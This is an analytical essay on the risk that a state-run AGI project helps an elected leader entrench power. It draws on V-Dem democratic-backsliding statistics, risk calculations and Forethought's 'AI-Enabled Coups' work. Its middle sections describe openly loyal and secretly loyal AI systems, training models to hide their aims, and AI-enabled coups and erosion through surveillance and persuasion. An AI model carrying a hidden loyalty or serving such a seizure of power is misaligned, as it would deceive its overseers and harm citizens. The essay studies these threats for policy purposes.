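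The project's staff would be in a weaker position than its commissioners. Under the executive order of February 2025, the president's and the attorney general's views of the law bind every employee of the executive branch. An engineer who believed an instruction was illegal could not rely on a different reading from the project's own lawyers. In early 2026 the administration also completed a rule that makes about 50,000 employees in policy-related jobs easier to dismiss. When Walters refused Dean in 1972, he had the support of Shultz, a cabinet secretary. A cabinet secretary who gave the same support today would have to expect to lose his job.

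Congress would still control the budget, which gives it real power over an AGI project that needs enormous amounts of electricity and computing. But that control is weaker than it was. A president who can let appropriations expire could withhold money from the office that inspects the project. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Pentagon used about $8 billion of leftover research money to pay soldiers. Few people objected to soldiers getting paid, but the payments showed that the executive can find money for something it badly wants to do.

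Courts would be even slower. Slaughter waited 15 months for a final answer, and the inspectors general won their argument but did not get their jobs back. A delay that long is tolerable in a dispute over a trade regulator, but in an AGI project the new managers could spend those months training a successor system to their own specification. A later ruling that they should never have had the job would not undo the training.

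The most effective checks on the president in 2025 and 2026 came from judges, state election officials and voters, whom he could not fire. None of them would be inside a federal AGI project. To keep operational control of an AGI away from the president, Congress would now have to put the project outside the executive branch or persuade five Supreme Court justices to treat AGI as they have treated the central bank.

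## How likely is a democracy to break down during the life of an AGI project?

The answer depends on the chance in any year that a democracy starts to backslide, the chance that backsliding ends in breakdown, and the chance that democracy later returns. Political scientists have estimated all three. Over thirty years, the risk of breakdown is about 1 percent if one trusts a model based on America's wealth and long democratic history, and above 30 percent if one treats a country as an average democracy.

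### How often backsliding starts

A January 2025 brief from the V-Dem Institute counts 64 episodes of backsliding in 54 countries between 1994 and 2023. V-Dem's count of democracies peaked at 100 in 2011 and fell to 91 by 2023, according to *Global Challenges to Democracy*. If the average over the thirty years was about 90, there were about 2,700 country-years of democracy, and backsliding began in about 2.4 percent of them. The yearly rate for a healthy democracy is a little higher, because the 2,700 includes years in which a country was already backsliding and couldn't begin a new episode.

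The brief also provides a rough check, since it reports that 54 percent of democracies had no backsliding after 1994. That implies a backsliding rate of about 2 percent a year. The true rate is probably higher, because some of these countries were democracies for only part of the period. For an average democracy, 2 to 3 percent a year seems about right.

These rates cover only declines that V-Dem eventually judged substantial, so a president who attacks the courts for a year and then gives up may not appear in the data.

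Recent data give little support to the idea that democratic decline is less likely to begin in rich countries. Nord and colleagues added ten countries to their list of autocratizers in 2025, including Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Half of the ten were liberal democracies when their declines began. The declines differ greatly in kind, though. The British one comes largely from lower ratings for freedom of expression and the media, and nobody has purged the British courts. V-Dem dates the start of the British decline to about 2020, roughly five years before it listed the country as an autocratizer.

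### How often backsliding ends in breakdown

Of the 44 countries that V-Dem now lists as autocratizing, 28 were democracies when their declines began. Fifteen of the 28 have broken down, which is 54 percent. (That this matches the share of democracies with no backsliding since 1994 is a coincidence.)

This figure is seriously biased because the list covers only declines that are still going on. Turkey left the list once its autocracy had stabilised, and South Korea left after its democracy withstood President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in December 2024, so the figure counts neither Turkey's breakdown nor South Korea's survival. It is hard to say whether these departures raise or lower the percentage.

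Recent cases have a clearer effect. V-Dem identified eight of the 13 surviving democracies only in its last two reports, and most of them have had little time to break down. Excluding those eight, 15 of 20 democracies broke down, or 75 percent. This may overcorrect, since some of the 15 breakdowns could also be recent cases.

Following every episode of democratic decline from its beginning, as the V-Dem Institute's brief does, is better. Of the 64 episodes that began between 1994 and 2023, 49 had a known outcome, and 41 of those (84 percent) ended in breakdown. That rate is probably too high, because a breakdown is known as soon as it happens, while survival is known only once the decline has stopped. If democracy survived in all 15 undecided episodes, the breakdown rate across all 64 would be 64 percent, and if it survived in none, 88 percent. *How democracies prevail* (2021), an earlier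 study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, found 36 breakdowns in 59 episodes since 1993, or 61 percent, though some of those episodes were also unfinished.

So 54 percent is probably too low for an average backsliding democracy, but it may still be too high for an established one. Nord and colleagues separate countries that had been stable before their decline from those that had recently become more democratic. In the second group, which includes Burkina Faso and Georgia, ten of 14 democracies have broken down. Subtracting this group from the total leaves 14 previously stable democracies, of which five (36 percent) have broken down, including Hungary, India, Mexico and Serbia. At least five of the other nine joined the list only in 2025, so the figure could easily rise.

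Democracies also take time to break down. By V-Dem's dates, Serbia's broke down about four years after its decline began, and Hungary's and India's after about eight years. A legislature that gave a healthy government control of AGI would therefore usually have some warning of a breakdown, if it recognised the decline as it happened.

### Why rich and old democracies usually survive

The best-known finding in this field is that richer democracies last longer. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by Adam Przeworski and three co-authors, covers 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000, in 1985 dollars, had an expected lifespan of about eight years, compared with a century for one with an income between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy had ever fallen with an income above $6,055, the level in Argentina when its army took power in 1976.

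Hungary was well above that level when V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy in 2018. But Przeworski defines democracy mainly by whether the rulers can lose an election. Orbán lost one in 2026, so by that test Hungary never stopped being a democracy. Part of the disagreement over resilience therefore comes from different definitions of breakdown.

V-Dem's stricter standard seems more useful for the AGI argument. A ruler who has tilted the elections but can still lose them is the kind who might use an AGI to make sure of winning. If researchers recorded a breakdown only once the opposition could no longer win, they would miss the period in which the AGI could do most of its harm.

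Daniel Treisman has made the most detailed statistical case for optimism. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) argues that recent backsliding is about what one should expect, because many of the countries that became democracies in the late twentieth century were poor and had new institutions. The share of the world's countries that are democracies remained near its record high.

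*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021, draft) uses a survival model, which estimates how a country's yearly risk of breakdown changes with its characteristics. In the version of the model based on Polity, an older set of democracy ratings, a country 2.7 times as rich as another has about 46 percent less risk. Each extra percentage point of economic growth lowers the risk by about 8 percent. A long unbroken history of democracy also lowers the risk, while past breakdowns raise it. Economic inequality, which many people consider dangerous, had no significant effect.

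Treisman also tested whether democracies fail because the public stops believing in them. Falling support for democracy was associated with later decline among electoral democracies, but he found no effect among liberal democracies. In Poland, Hungary and the United States, support tended to rise as the quality of democracy fell. Opinion polls are therefore a poor early warning of democratic decline in the countries most likely to build AGI.

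But he also found that among countries Freedom House downgraded from "free" after 1972, elected incumbents were responsible for 76 percent of the cases and coups for 23 percent. The threat therefore comes mostly from people who would have a legal right to run a state-owned AGI.

Other scholars reach similar conclusions. Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argue in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) that people confuse backsliding with breakdown, and that rich or long-lived democracies often backslide without breaking down. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way point out in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* (2023) that most of the democracies founded between 1975 and 2000 outlived the favourable conditions in which they began. They credit economic development, the growth of cities and the difficulty of consolidating an autocracy. Levitsky has since become far more pessimistic about the United States.

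Mounk (2022), in *The Danger is Real*, replied that Brownlee and Miao were trying to revive a consensus that had long been dead. That is too dismissive, because the statistical link between wealth and democratic survival is strong and no single case can refute it. But Mounk has a point that the link offers limited reassurance. The older data include many coups, which rich countries rarely suffer, and few cases of slow aggrandizement in a rich country. Hungary and the United States are two of the main tests of whether wealth also protects against aggrandizement, and the outcome in the United States is not yet known.

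### How often democracy comes back

V-Dem's researchers have also counted recoveries. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a category for declines that are closely followed by, and linked to, a period of democratization. V-Dem calls the decline and recovery together a U-turn and allows at most five years between them. The version published in 2025 covers 1900 to 2023 and finds that 102 of 198 declines, or 52 percent, became U-turns. Over the last thirty years the share was 73 percent. About nine in ten U-turns brought democracy back to its old level or higher.

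These figures include declines in countries that were never democracies, so a dictatorship that becomes harsher and then returns to its previous state can count as a U-turn. More relevantly, the V-Dem Institute's brief reports that 54 percent of the democracies that broke down in the last thirty years recovered in a U-turn.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) asked in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* whether such recoveries last. They used V-Dem's data for 1900 to 2022 and kept only the 40 turnarounds that ended in democracy. They counted a recovery as enduring if the country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index did not fall by more than 0.05 in the next five years. About 82 percent of recoveries before 1994 endured by this measure. Of the 21 since then, only those in Mali and Malawi did, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

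The test was harder to pass than it sounds. Five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would endure. Two of the other 16 passed, which is still only one in eight. The test also allowed a fall of only 0.05, half of what V-Dem requires to declare a new episode of autocratization, so a country could fail the test and remain a democracy throughout.

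The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Democracy often returns after a breakdown, but it is often fragile when it does. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) is more pessimistic than either study, finding that only four of the 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 have reversed the decline. Its definition covers gradual erosion under elected governments, so it may leave out many countries that recovered from a coup. If so, its count is the most relevant to AGI, though it is also the smallest.

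Recovery becomes much less likely with time. The V-Dem Institute says that successful reversals began, on average, four to six years after the decline started, or about one electoral cycle. It found no democracy that broke down, kept declining for more than a decade, and then returned to its earlier level, except possibly Bolivia. Hungary may become another exception.

A shaky recovery also protects a country less when later governments would inherit an AGI project. A country that swings between democrats and would-be autocrats may be a democracy in most years and still hand the project to an autocrat several times. Only one of them has to entrench himself for the loss to be permanent.

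### A worked example

As an illustration, if backsliding has a yearly chance *o* of starting and a chance *b* of then leading to breakdown, the risk of breakdown over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *o* × *b*)ⁿ. If *o* is 1 percent and *b* is 54 percent, the risk is 0.54 percent in one year, about 5 percent over ten years and about 15 percent over thirty.

| Yearly chance of onset | Chance of breakdown after onset | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 30 years |
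|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 5% | 15% |
| 2.4% | 36% | 8% | 23% |
| 2.4% | 54% | 12% | 32% |
| 3% | 54% | 15% | 39% |
| 2.4% | 84% | 18% | 46% |

The 2.4 percent onset rate comes from V-Dem's count of episodes, and the 1 percent rate represents a safer-than-average country. One can check the table by calculating breakdown risk directly, without a separate onset rate. The 41 known breakdowns in roughly 2,700 country-years give a yearly risk of about 1.5 percent, or 14 percent over ten years and 37 percent over thirty. The row with 3 percent onset is therefore close to the historical record for an average democracy.

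The formula depends on several assumptions, none of which is quite true.

- The risk is the same every year. In Treisman's model it falls as a democracy ages, and rises when the economy shrinks.
- Each year is independent of the last, so a country that has just survived an episode is as good as new. In January 2025 the V-Dem Institute listed the United States, with Brazil and Poland, among democracies that had recently avoided breakdown. A year later Nord and colleagues had it declining again.
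- Breakdown follows onset at once. If it always took five years, the ten-year risk in the middle row would fall from 12 percent to about 6.
- The country is not backsliding when the project begins.

With these reservations, 5 to 20 percent is a reasonable estimate of the risk that a democracy breaks down within a decade, if we know nothing else about it. Even 5 percent is enough to support premise 2, the claim that an elected executive may turn autocratic during the project's life.

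The same arithmetic applies to Forethought's proposal for a coalition of democracies. Suppose that five countries share a project and each has a 12 percent chance of breaking down into autocracy within ten years. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one breaks down is about 47 percent, but the chance that a majority do is only about 1.4 percent. The real chance of losing a majority is higher, because democracies tend to decline at the same time. V-Dem counted 12 countries autocratizing in 2005 and 44 in 2025, a rise that is hard to explain if each country's decline is independent of the others.

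### Do past rates apply to the United States?

The calculation above starts with a healthy democracy. By V-Dem's measure, the United States is already backsliding, so only the chance of breakdown remains to be estimated. The table's ten-year figures are therefore much too low for the United States. V-Dem's data would suggest a risk of 36 percent, 54 percent or more, depending on the comparison group.

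Treisman's approach gives a very different answer. An estimate on the political science site Good Authority, which also uses Polity's ratings, puts the American risk at up to 1 in 25 a year in the nineteenth century and less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. No democracy had ever failed with a risk that low. A risk of 1 in 3,000 a year comes to about 1 percent over thirty years. Treisman distinguishes breakdown from decline, and according to a Stanford summary of one of his talks, he still thought it quite plausible that the quality of American democracy would erode.

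There are good reasons to doubt the 1 in 3,000 estimate. By the same method, the risk in Germany in 1932 was 78 times as high, but still less than 3 percent for the year. Hitler became chancellor the following January, so a democracy can evidently fail even when a model of this kind gives a very low probability of failure.

The number is also more precise than the evidence allows. Suppose researchers observed 25 rich, old democracies for sixty years each and saw no breakdowns. Even if the true risk were 1 in 500 a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in those 1,500 country-years. Choosing 1 in 3,000 over 1 in 500 therefore means trusting the shape of the model. Polity's own coders later complicated the estimate by scoring the United States just below their threshold for democracy at the end of 2020, after President Trump tried to overturn his election defeat, and back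 above it a year later.

The model also leaves out political polarization, which many scholars consider important. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists it among four threats that can weaken a democracy, along with conflict over who belongs to the political community, high and rising inequality, and executive aggrandizement. Treisman tested inequality but could not find a usable measure of polarization. V-Dem's, he noted, rated the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide. He was right to reject it, but without a measure of polarization the model cannot distinguish a bitterly divided rich country from a contented one. In *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, Chong and Gradstein studied 202 countries since 1900 and found that polarization destabilises democracies more than autocracies, and that it rises before democracies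 collapse.

V-Dem's rates have the opposite weakness. Most of the democracies that broke down were younger and poorer than the United States, and few had a similar federal system of elections. The V-Dem Institute reports that a strong judiciary and long democratic experience make breakdown less likely once a decline has begun. The United States has that experience, and V-Dem's ratings of its courts have fallen much less than those of Congress. The 2026 midterms are further evidence against an imminent breakdown.

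A risk of 5 to 25 percent over the next ten years is easier to defend than 1 in 3,000 a year or an even chance, neither of which seems credible after the events of 2025 and 2026. This range is a judgment, and no dataset can narrow it much. Even 5 percent is many times the risk that Treisman's approach implied a decade ago.

### Would AGI change the rates?

All of these figures come from a world without AGI, and Treisman warns that his forecasts hold only if past patterns continue. A country's wealth and growth are among the factors in his model, which would predict a lower risk of breakdown if AGI increased both.

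Whether that prediction would hold depends on why wealth protects democracy. One explanation Treisman cites is that educated, well-connected citizens can monitor their rulers and resist a power grab. Another is that a government that depends on taxes has to bargain with taxpayers. Oil can undo this protection, because a ruler with plenty of oil money depends less on taxes and can pay for patronage and police. In the Freedom House data, oil and gas income was associated with a higher risk of breakdown, but the other measures showed no significant effect.

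Income from a state-owned AGI could affect democracy more like oil revenue than like ordinary economic growth. The country would be rich, but the money would come from a single source that the government controlled, and the government would depend less on its citizens' work. Treisman's model would then give the country a low risk of breakdown because of its income, even though it had lost what protected other rich democracies. If the income were instead spread among many companies and households, the old relationship between wealth and democratic survival might hold.

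AGI could also change how often backsliding starts. If it causes mass unemployment, voters might become angrier and more divided. Control of an AGI would be a larger prize than any office has offered before, so it might attract more ruthless candidates. Nobody has good evidence on the size of either effect.

The chance of recovery is easier to reason about, because it can't fall below zero. In the middle row of the table, the ten-year risk of breakdown is 12 percent. If 54 percent of democracies that break down recover, the risk of a breakdown without recovery is about 6 percent. If AGI made recovery impossible and changed nothing else, that risk would rise to 12 percent, roughly doubling the chance of lasting autocracy. To raise the risk further, AGI would also have to make backsliding more common or more likely to end in breakdown.

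## What would AGI add to the means of a leader who wants to stay in power?

AGI would be most dangerous if it could help leaders both break down a democracy and prevent its recovery. Whether it could depends largely on what those leaders now need other people to do.

### Why rulers need other people

A government relies on people to collect taxes, search files, make arrests and guard buildings, and any of them can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. When the Nixon White House gave the head of the tax service a list of opponents to investigate, he locked it in a safe. An AI system trained to investigate anyone the White House named would have begun investigating the people on the list.

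*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people could lose influence without a machine revolt, argues that much of the good behaviour of states comes from their dependence on their citizens. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a selfish reason to build schools and extend political rights. Tax collection works because most people pay without being forced. Even a totalitarian ruler has to staff the security forces, and so cannot do too much harm to the groups they recruit from. The paper suggests that these pressures may do more than elections to keep governments in line with their citizens. This is hard to test because every government so far has faced them.

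Leaders' dependence on people is an unreliable check on their power. Hoover's agents carried out his schemes for years, and the Turkish state kept running after Erdoğan's purge. But a purge is difficult for the leader, who has to find loyal replacements and then worry about their loyalty too, as Erdoğan found when Gülen's followers turned from allies into enemies.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI would solve this problem for the leader. It estimates that a company could afford millions or even billions of copies of an AI system by 2030 if AI ran as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy would work around the clock, and the leader would not need to win it over. The paper also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. These are projections,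 and no robot can yet do everything a soldier or police officer does.

Honest governments would want obedient AI too, because an official who ignores a minister's lawful instructions thwarts the voters who elected the government. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) suggests that AGI could convey a legislature's wishes to agencies more reliably than people do, and judge similar cases more consistently. A healthy democracy would therefore have good reasons to automate its civil service. It might not notice the loss of officials who could refuse orders until a later leader gave orders that should be refused.

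### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors that could let a small group seize power. One is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Such loyalty could develop without anybody planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots then follow some illegal orders. It would be hard to write a better rule, because a head of state does have real authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is.

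State control makes it more likely that an AGI will be openly loyal to the head of government. A president who commands the AGI project can tell its engineers to make the system put the president's instructions first. If the president had to buy AI from a company instead, the company would have to agree to this, and it may have other customers who would object.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while working for somebody else, and it could pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped to build. In experiments, researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought judged in 2025 that this deception was basic and that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult. Better AI could make hidden loyalties harder to find, especially if the auditors' own systems were weaker than the one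 they were checking.

An executive at an AI company is the person most likely to give an AGI a hidden loyalty, so state control probably reduces this risk somewhat. A government can vet the staff and demand the code and training data that a company might keep from outside auditors. But the director of a public project could also build in a hidden loyalty, and secrecy rules would leave fewer outsiders able to catch it. A leader who expects to lose the next election has a special reason to want one, because a secretly loyal AGI might keep working for the loser, while an openly loyal one would pass to the winner.

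The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought expects rising costs and faster AI research to reduce the number of leading projects, and says a government that centralised development could gain a lead of many years. Senior officials could then demand private use of the best systems on national security grounds. State control makes exclusive access more likely if the government merges labs or imposes heavy secrecy, and less likely if it keeps several labs separate and shares their systems with the legislature and the courts.

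Exclusive access may be the most important of the three for democratic backsliding. If the opposition, the newspapers and the judges had AI as good as the government's, they could use it to find the government's errors and contest its claims, though the government would still control the police.

### Sudden seizure and slow erosion

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Coups are very rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In South Korea in December 2024, for example, many soldiers were reluctant to enforce martial law. An army of autonomous weapons that obeyed one person would remove this protection, and a leader would need to control only part of such an army.

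This kind of seizure requires an army that has deployed large numbers of machines able to replace soldiers without human help, and no country has one. Forethought argues that military competition could plausibly produce such an army once AI speeds up weapons research. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on several things that have not happened.

Slow erosion of democracy requires much less technology than a robot coup. It consists mostly of office work, such as choosing whom to audit, drafting decrees and writing messages to voters, and AI can already do some of this. It also does not require the leader to give an obviously illegal order. Erosion is therefore likely to become easier well before a robot coup becomes possible. A government that has already weakened its courts and legislature would find it easier to decide whom the army's robots obey.

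### One path of erosion, step by step

An elected leader who has inherited operational control of an AGI project and wants to make losing the next election unlikely might start by replacing civil servants who use their own judgment with AI systems that follow instructions. Forethought is especially concerned about such replacements in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Bullock and colleagues warn that if AGI systems are controllable and nobody deliberately spreads that control, very few people will end up making the decisions.

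Governments already use AI widely, but mostly to assist officials. Bullock and colleagues describe a US federal inventory, begun in 2023, of more than 1,000 uses. Most produced or summarised data, or advised a human official, and none was an agent that handled varied, complex work by itself. A case from 2025 came closer to what a leader in a hurry might want. ProPublica reported that the Department of Government Efficiency had used an AI tool to identify dispensable contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool marked more than 2,000, but it read only the beginning of each contract and sometimes badly overstated the value. The department said that its staff checked the results, so people still made the final decisions. An AI that could reliably run a whole agency, including the cases that need judgment, is still hypothetical.

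The next step is selective enforcement. Most governments have legal powers they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. Bullock and colleagues describe how cheap monitoring could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every small offence. Their example is Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through empty junctions without stopping. American regulators made Tesla recall it in 2022, although the police seldom bother human drivers who do the same. A leader who wanted to hurt opponents would apply perfect enforcement only to them. India's investigators were already concentrating on opposition politicians without AGI, and with it they could search every opponent's tax returns, building permits and loan applications for mistakes.

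Mortgage applications have already served this purpose in the United States. In 2025 Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud, including New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who denied wrongdoing. There is no public evidence that he used AI to find the cases, although Fannie Mae, the mortgage company he chaired, had hired the software firm Palantir that May to detect fraud with AI. Accusing James proved easier than prosecuting her. The federal prosecutor responsible for her case, Erik Siebert, reportedly thought the evidence too weak and left under pressure from Trump. His replacement, one of Trump's former lawyers, obtained an indictment, but a judge dismissed it because her appointment was unlawful. Two grand juries then declined to issue a new indictment.

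An AGI could have done the work of Siebert's office, but it could not have replaced the judge or the grand jurors without a change in the law. Selective enforcement can still hurt people who are never convicted, since an investigation costs them money and frightens donors. AI would make investigations much cheaper to start, even if it did not help prosecutors win convictions.

A leader can use surveillance to find out whom to target. Spyware such as Pegasus collects private messages, but the need for people to read them has always limited how many people a government can follow closely. At a federal trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that a special team had looked into about 5,000 people, most of them named by a website that lists critics of Israel, and had written reports on between 100 and 200 of them. Language models can already read and sort text on a far larger scale.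 In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, that were using ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring protests abroad.

These systems make mistakes, and a wrongly accused person may have trouble finding out why. They also do not stop protests by themselves. Hungary's 2025 ban on Budapest Pride let the police identify marchers by facial recognition and fine them, but people marched anyway, and the police later said they would not act against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a sufficiently advanced state could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. No evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows that AI can do this. Watching known activists is much easier than predicting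 which ordinary people will join a crowd.

Legal strategy turns the leader's aims into rules that courts may accept. Forethought imagines a leader using a huge AI workforce to find loopholes and dismantle checks and balances while keeping plausible deniability. Governments already use AI for routine legal analysis. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency had built a tool to identify which of about 200,000 federal rules the law did not require, aiming to abolish half of them. The housing department had used it to decide on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had misread the law several times. That October, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft rulings containing serious errors.

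Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but skill at legal research doesn't imply the ability to find a weakness in a constitution that every expert has missed. Whether AI could do that is still conjecture, and some leaders would hardly need it. Fidesz, for example, worked out without AI that two-thirds of parliament could repeal a four-fifths rule. AI would probably help most with legal strategy in countries such as India and the United States, where a leader cannot easily amend the constitution and has to work through thousands of existing statutes.

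The leader still has to face voters in the end, so persuasion matters, and the experimental evidence for it is better than for the other steps. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025) describes an experiment run before the 2024 American election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually do. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about ten points.

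Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments with more capable ones, which may persuade better. But the participants had agreed to take part, and most voters would not sit through a conversation with the government's chatbot. The leader's opponents could also talk to voters. A leader might gain more by influencing the AI assistants that people already use for news and advice. Forethought's idea of landslide victories through perfectly targeted messages goes far beyond what any experiment has shown, but a shift of two or three points would be enough to win a close election.

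The five steps also reinforce each other. Surveillance finds targets for selective enforcement, for example, and an automated civil service has fewer people who might reveal what the government is doing. A leader could benefit from some of the steps without completing all five.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Besides the erosion path, in which AGI strengthens the state, Bullock and colleagues see a danger that AGI could leave the state too weak. They start from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are both powerful and roughly in balance. In the book's terms, a state that is too strong becomes a despotic Leviathan, which suppresses society, and one that is too weak becomes an absent Leviathan, which cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. The corridor between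 them is narrow partly because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly help one side more than the other.

Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It would make citizens and their transactions much easier for the state to see, as electronic payments did when they replaced cash. But it could also help people hide, for instance by creating false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for investigators to follow. If companies, activists and criminals adopted AGI faster than the government did, people might stop relying on the government or obeying it. Hammond thinks this weak-state outcome is the default. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan*, he predicts that slow-moving governments will either break up or retreat to a few core tasks.

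*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to measure the corridor by using language models to rate how strong state and society were in different countries over time. It places Britain and the United States inside the corridor, with the American state somewhat stronger relative to society than the British one. China leaves the corridor in 1949 and Iran after 1979. These results match the book's classification, but the book was presumably in the models' training data, so the agreement is weak support. The paper also says that state power in Congo rose under Mobutu and then collapsed around independence in 1960, although Mobutu didn't take power until 1965.

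The idea of a corridor is still useful for thinking about nationalization because it shows that keeping AGI away from the government also has risks. A state too weak to regulate AGI companies could not protect its citizens from them, and frightened voters might turn to a leader who promised to restore order. But treating the state as a single force hides what happens in executive aggrandizement. Orbán made the Hungarian government stronger by weakening other parts of the state. An AGI used only by the executive could strengthen it in the same way, even if the state as a whole gained no power over society.

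A country could also suffer from both problems at once. Its government might be unable to control a company that owned most of the country's computing power, but still be able to watch and punish individual citizens.

### Concentration without a coup

The leader in the erosion path has a plan, but Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody had one. Her article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, describes three processes that could reinforce one another. People may use AI to seize control of institutions. AI may replace workers and make its owners so rich that they can ignore those institutions. And the public may lose the ability to understand what is happening, because events move too fast or because people depend on AI advisers that favour whoever built them.

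Elections could continue throughout. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar imagined a future United States in which small groups within the parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by promising better state handouts, and most voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People still have the right to vote, but most no longer have work they could refuse to do, so they have lost their main source of leverage.

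Her worry about work applies to a head of government as much as to an oligarch. Today, a leader facing a general strike would have to negotiate. If AI did nearly all the work, the leader could wait out the strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that a government loses less by repressing people who contribute little to the economy.

A state that took control of AGI would not necessarily stay in charge. In a hypothetical scenario in 80,000 Hours' profile, the American government merges all AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. One company supplies the council's computer systems and AI advisers, and its executives gradually come to make all the important decisions. A real government would have the same weakness if it nationalized AGI without employing people who understood it, because it would depend on the advice of managers at the companies it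 had taken over.

Hadshar does not claim much certainty, and in *New 80k problem profile*, a note accompanying the article, she says that the article does not represent a consensus. Some people working on the subject expect deliberate seizures of power, while others expect economic forces to cause most of the harm. Those in the first group disagree about whether to fear company executives or heads of state most. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its level at the end of 2025. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome with very bad effects.

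The strongest reason for doubt is that almost everybody would lose, including most people who are powerful now. Hadshar replies that they may not notice in time, may be busy with a war or mass unemployment, or may accept a share of the wealth. Voters did punish a president's party in November 2026, after he had spent two years gaining power quickly and in public. They might find it harder to react to a change that made them richer and that no one was obviously responsible for.

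### How quickly could this happen?

The best-known sceptics of rapid change are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It accepts that AI may transform society, but rejects the picture of AI as a superintelligent being beyond human control. A review on the law site Jotwell explains how they divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion takes the longest, because organisations have to change how they work and make sure the tool is reliable, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

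Sceptics think a government could not replace its officials as soon as AGI exists, and Bullock and colleagues give an example that supports this view. A tax department tried an AI model for detecting fraudulent firms, and the model flagged firms that inspectors then confirmed did not exist. But the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure for doing so, a problem that better AI would not have fixed.

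Progress in AI has been very fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Bullock and colleagues reported a score of 49 percent for a leading model. Before the end of 2025, the best models scored about 80 percent. This is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it appears, because they claim that high scores do not show how useful a system will be at work, and they never claimed that scores would stop rising. Models may also have seen some of the problems during training. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers who adopted their view because one new model disappointed them had misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not refute it. In May 2026, Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* still treated the question as open.

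Adoption is a better test, and the evidence on it is mixed. O'Reilly relays one of Narayanan's favourite examples, the use of models that reason at length before answering. Nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users were using one on a given day. Then, in August 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT choose a reasoning model for the user. Within days, according to Sam Altman, the shares rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of paying users. Adoption had been slow when it depended on millions of individual choices, but one company was able to speed it up by choosing for its users.

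A head of government can sometimes make AI available to a whole workforce at once. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform with Google's AI to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. People with access may not use it, and a chatbot does not replace a military officer. But a leader who controlled both the AGI project and the civil service could introduce AGI throughout the civil service without waiting for thousands of separate organisations to decide to adopt it.

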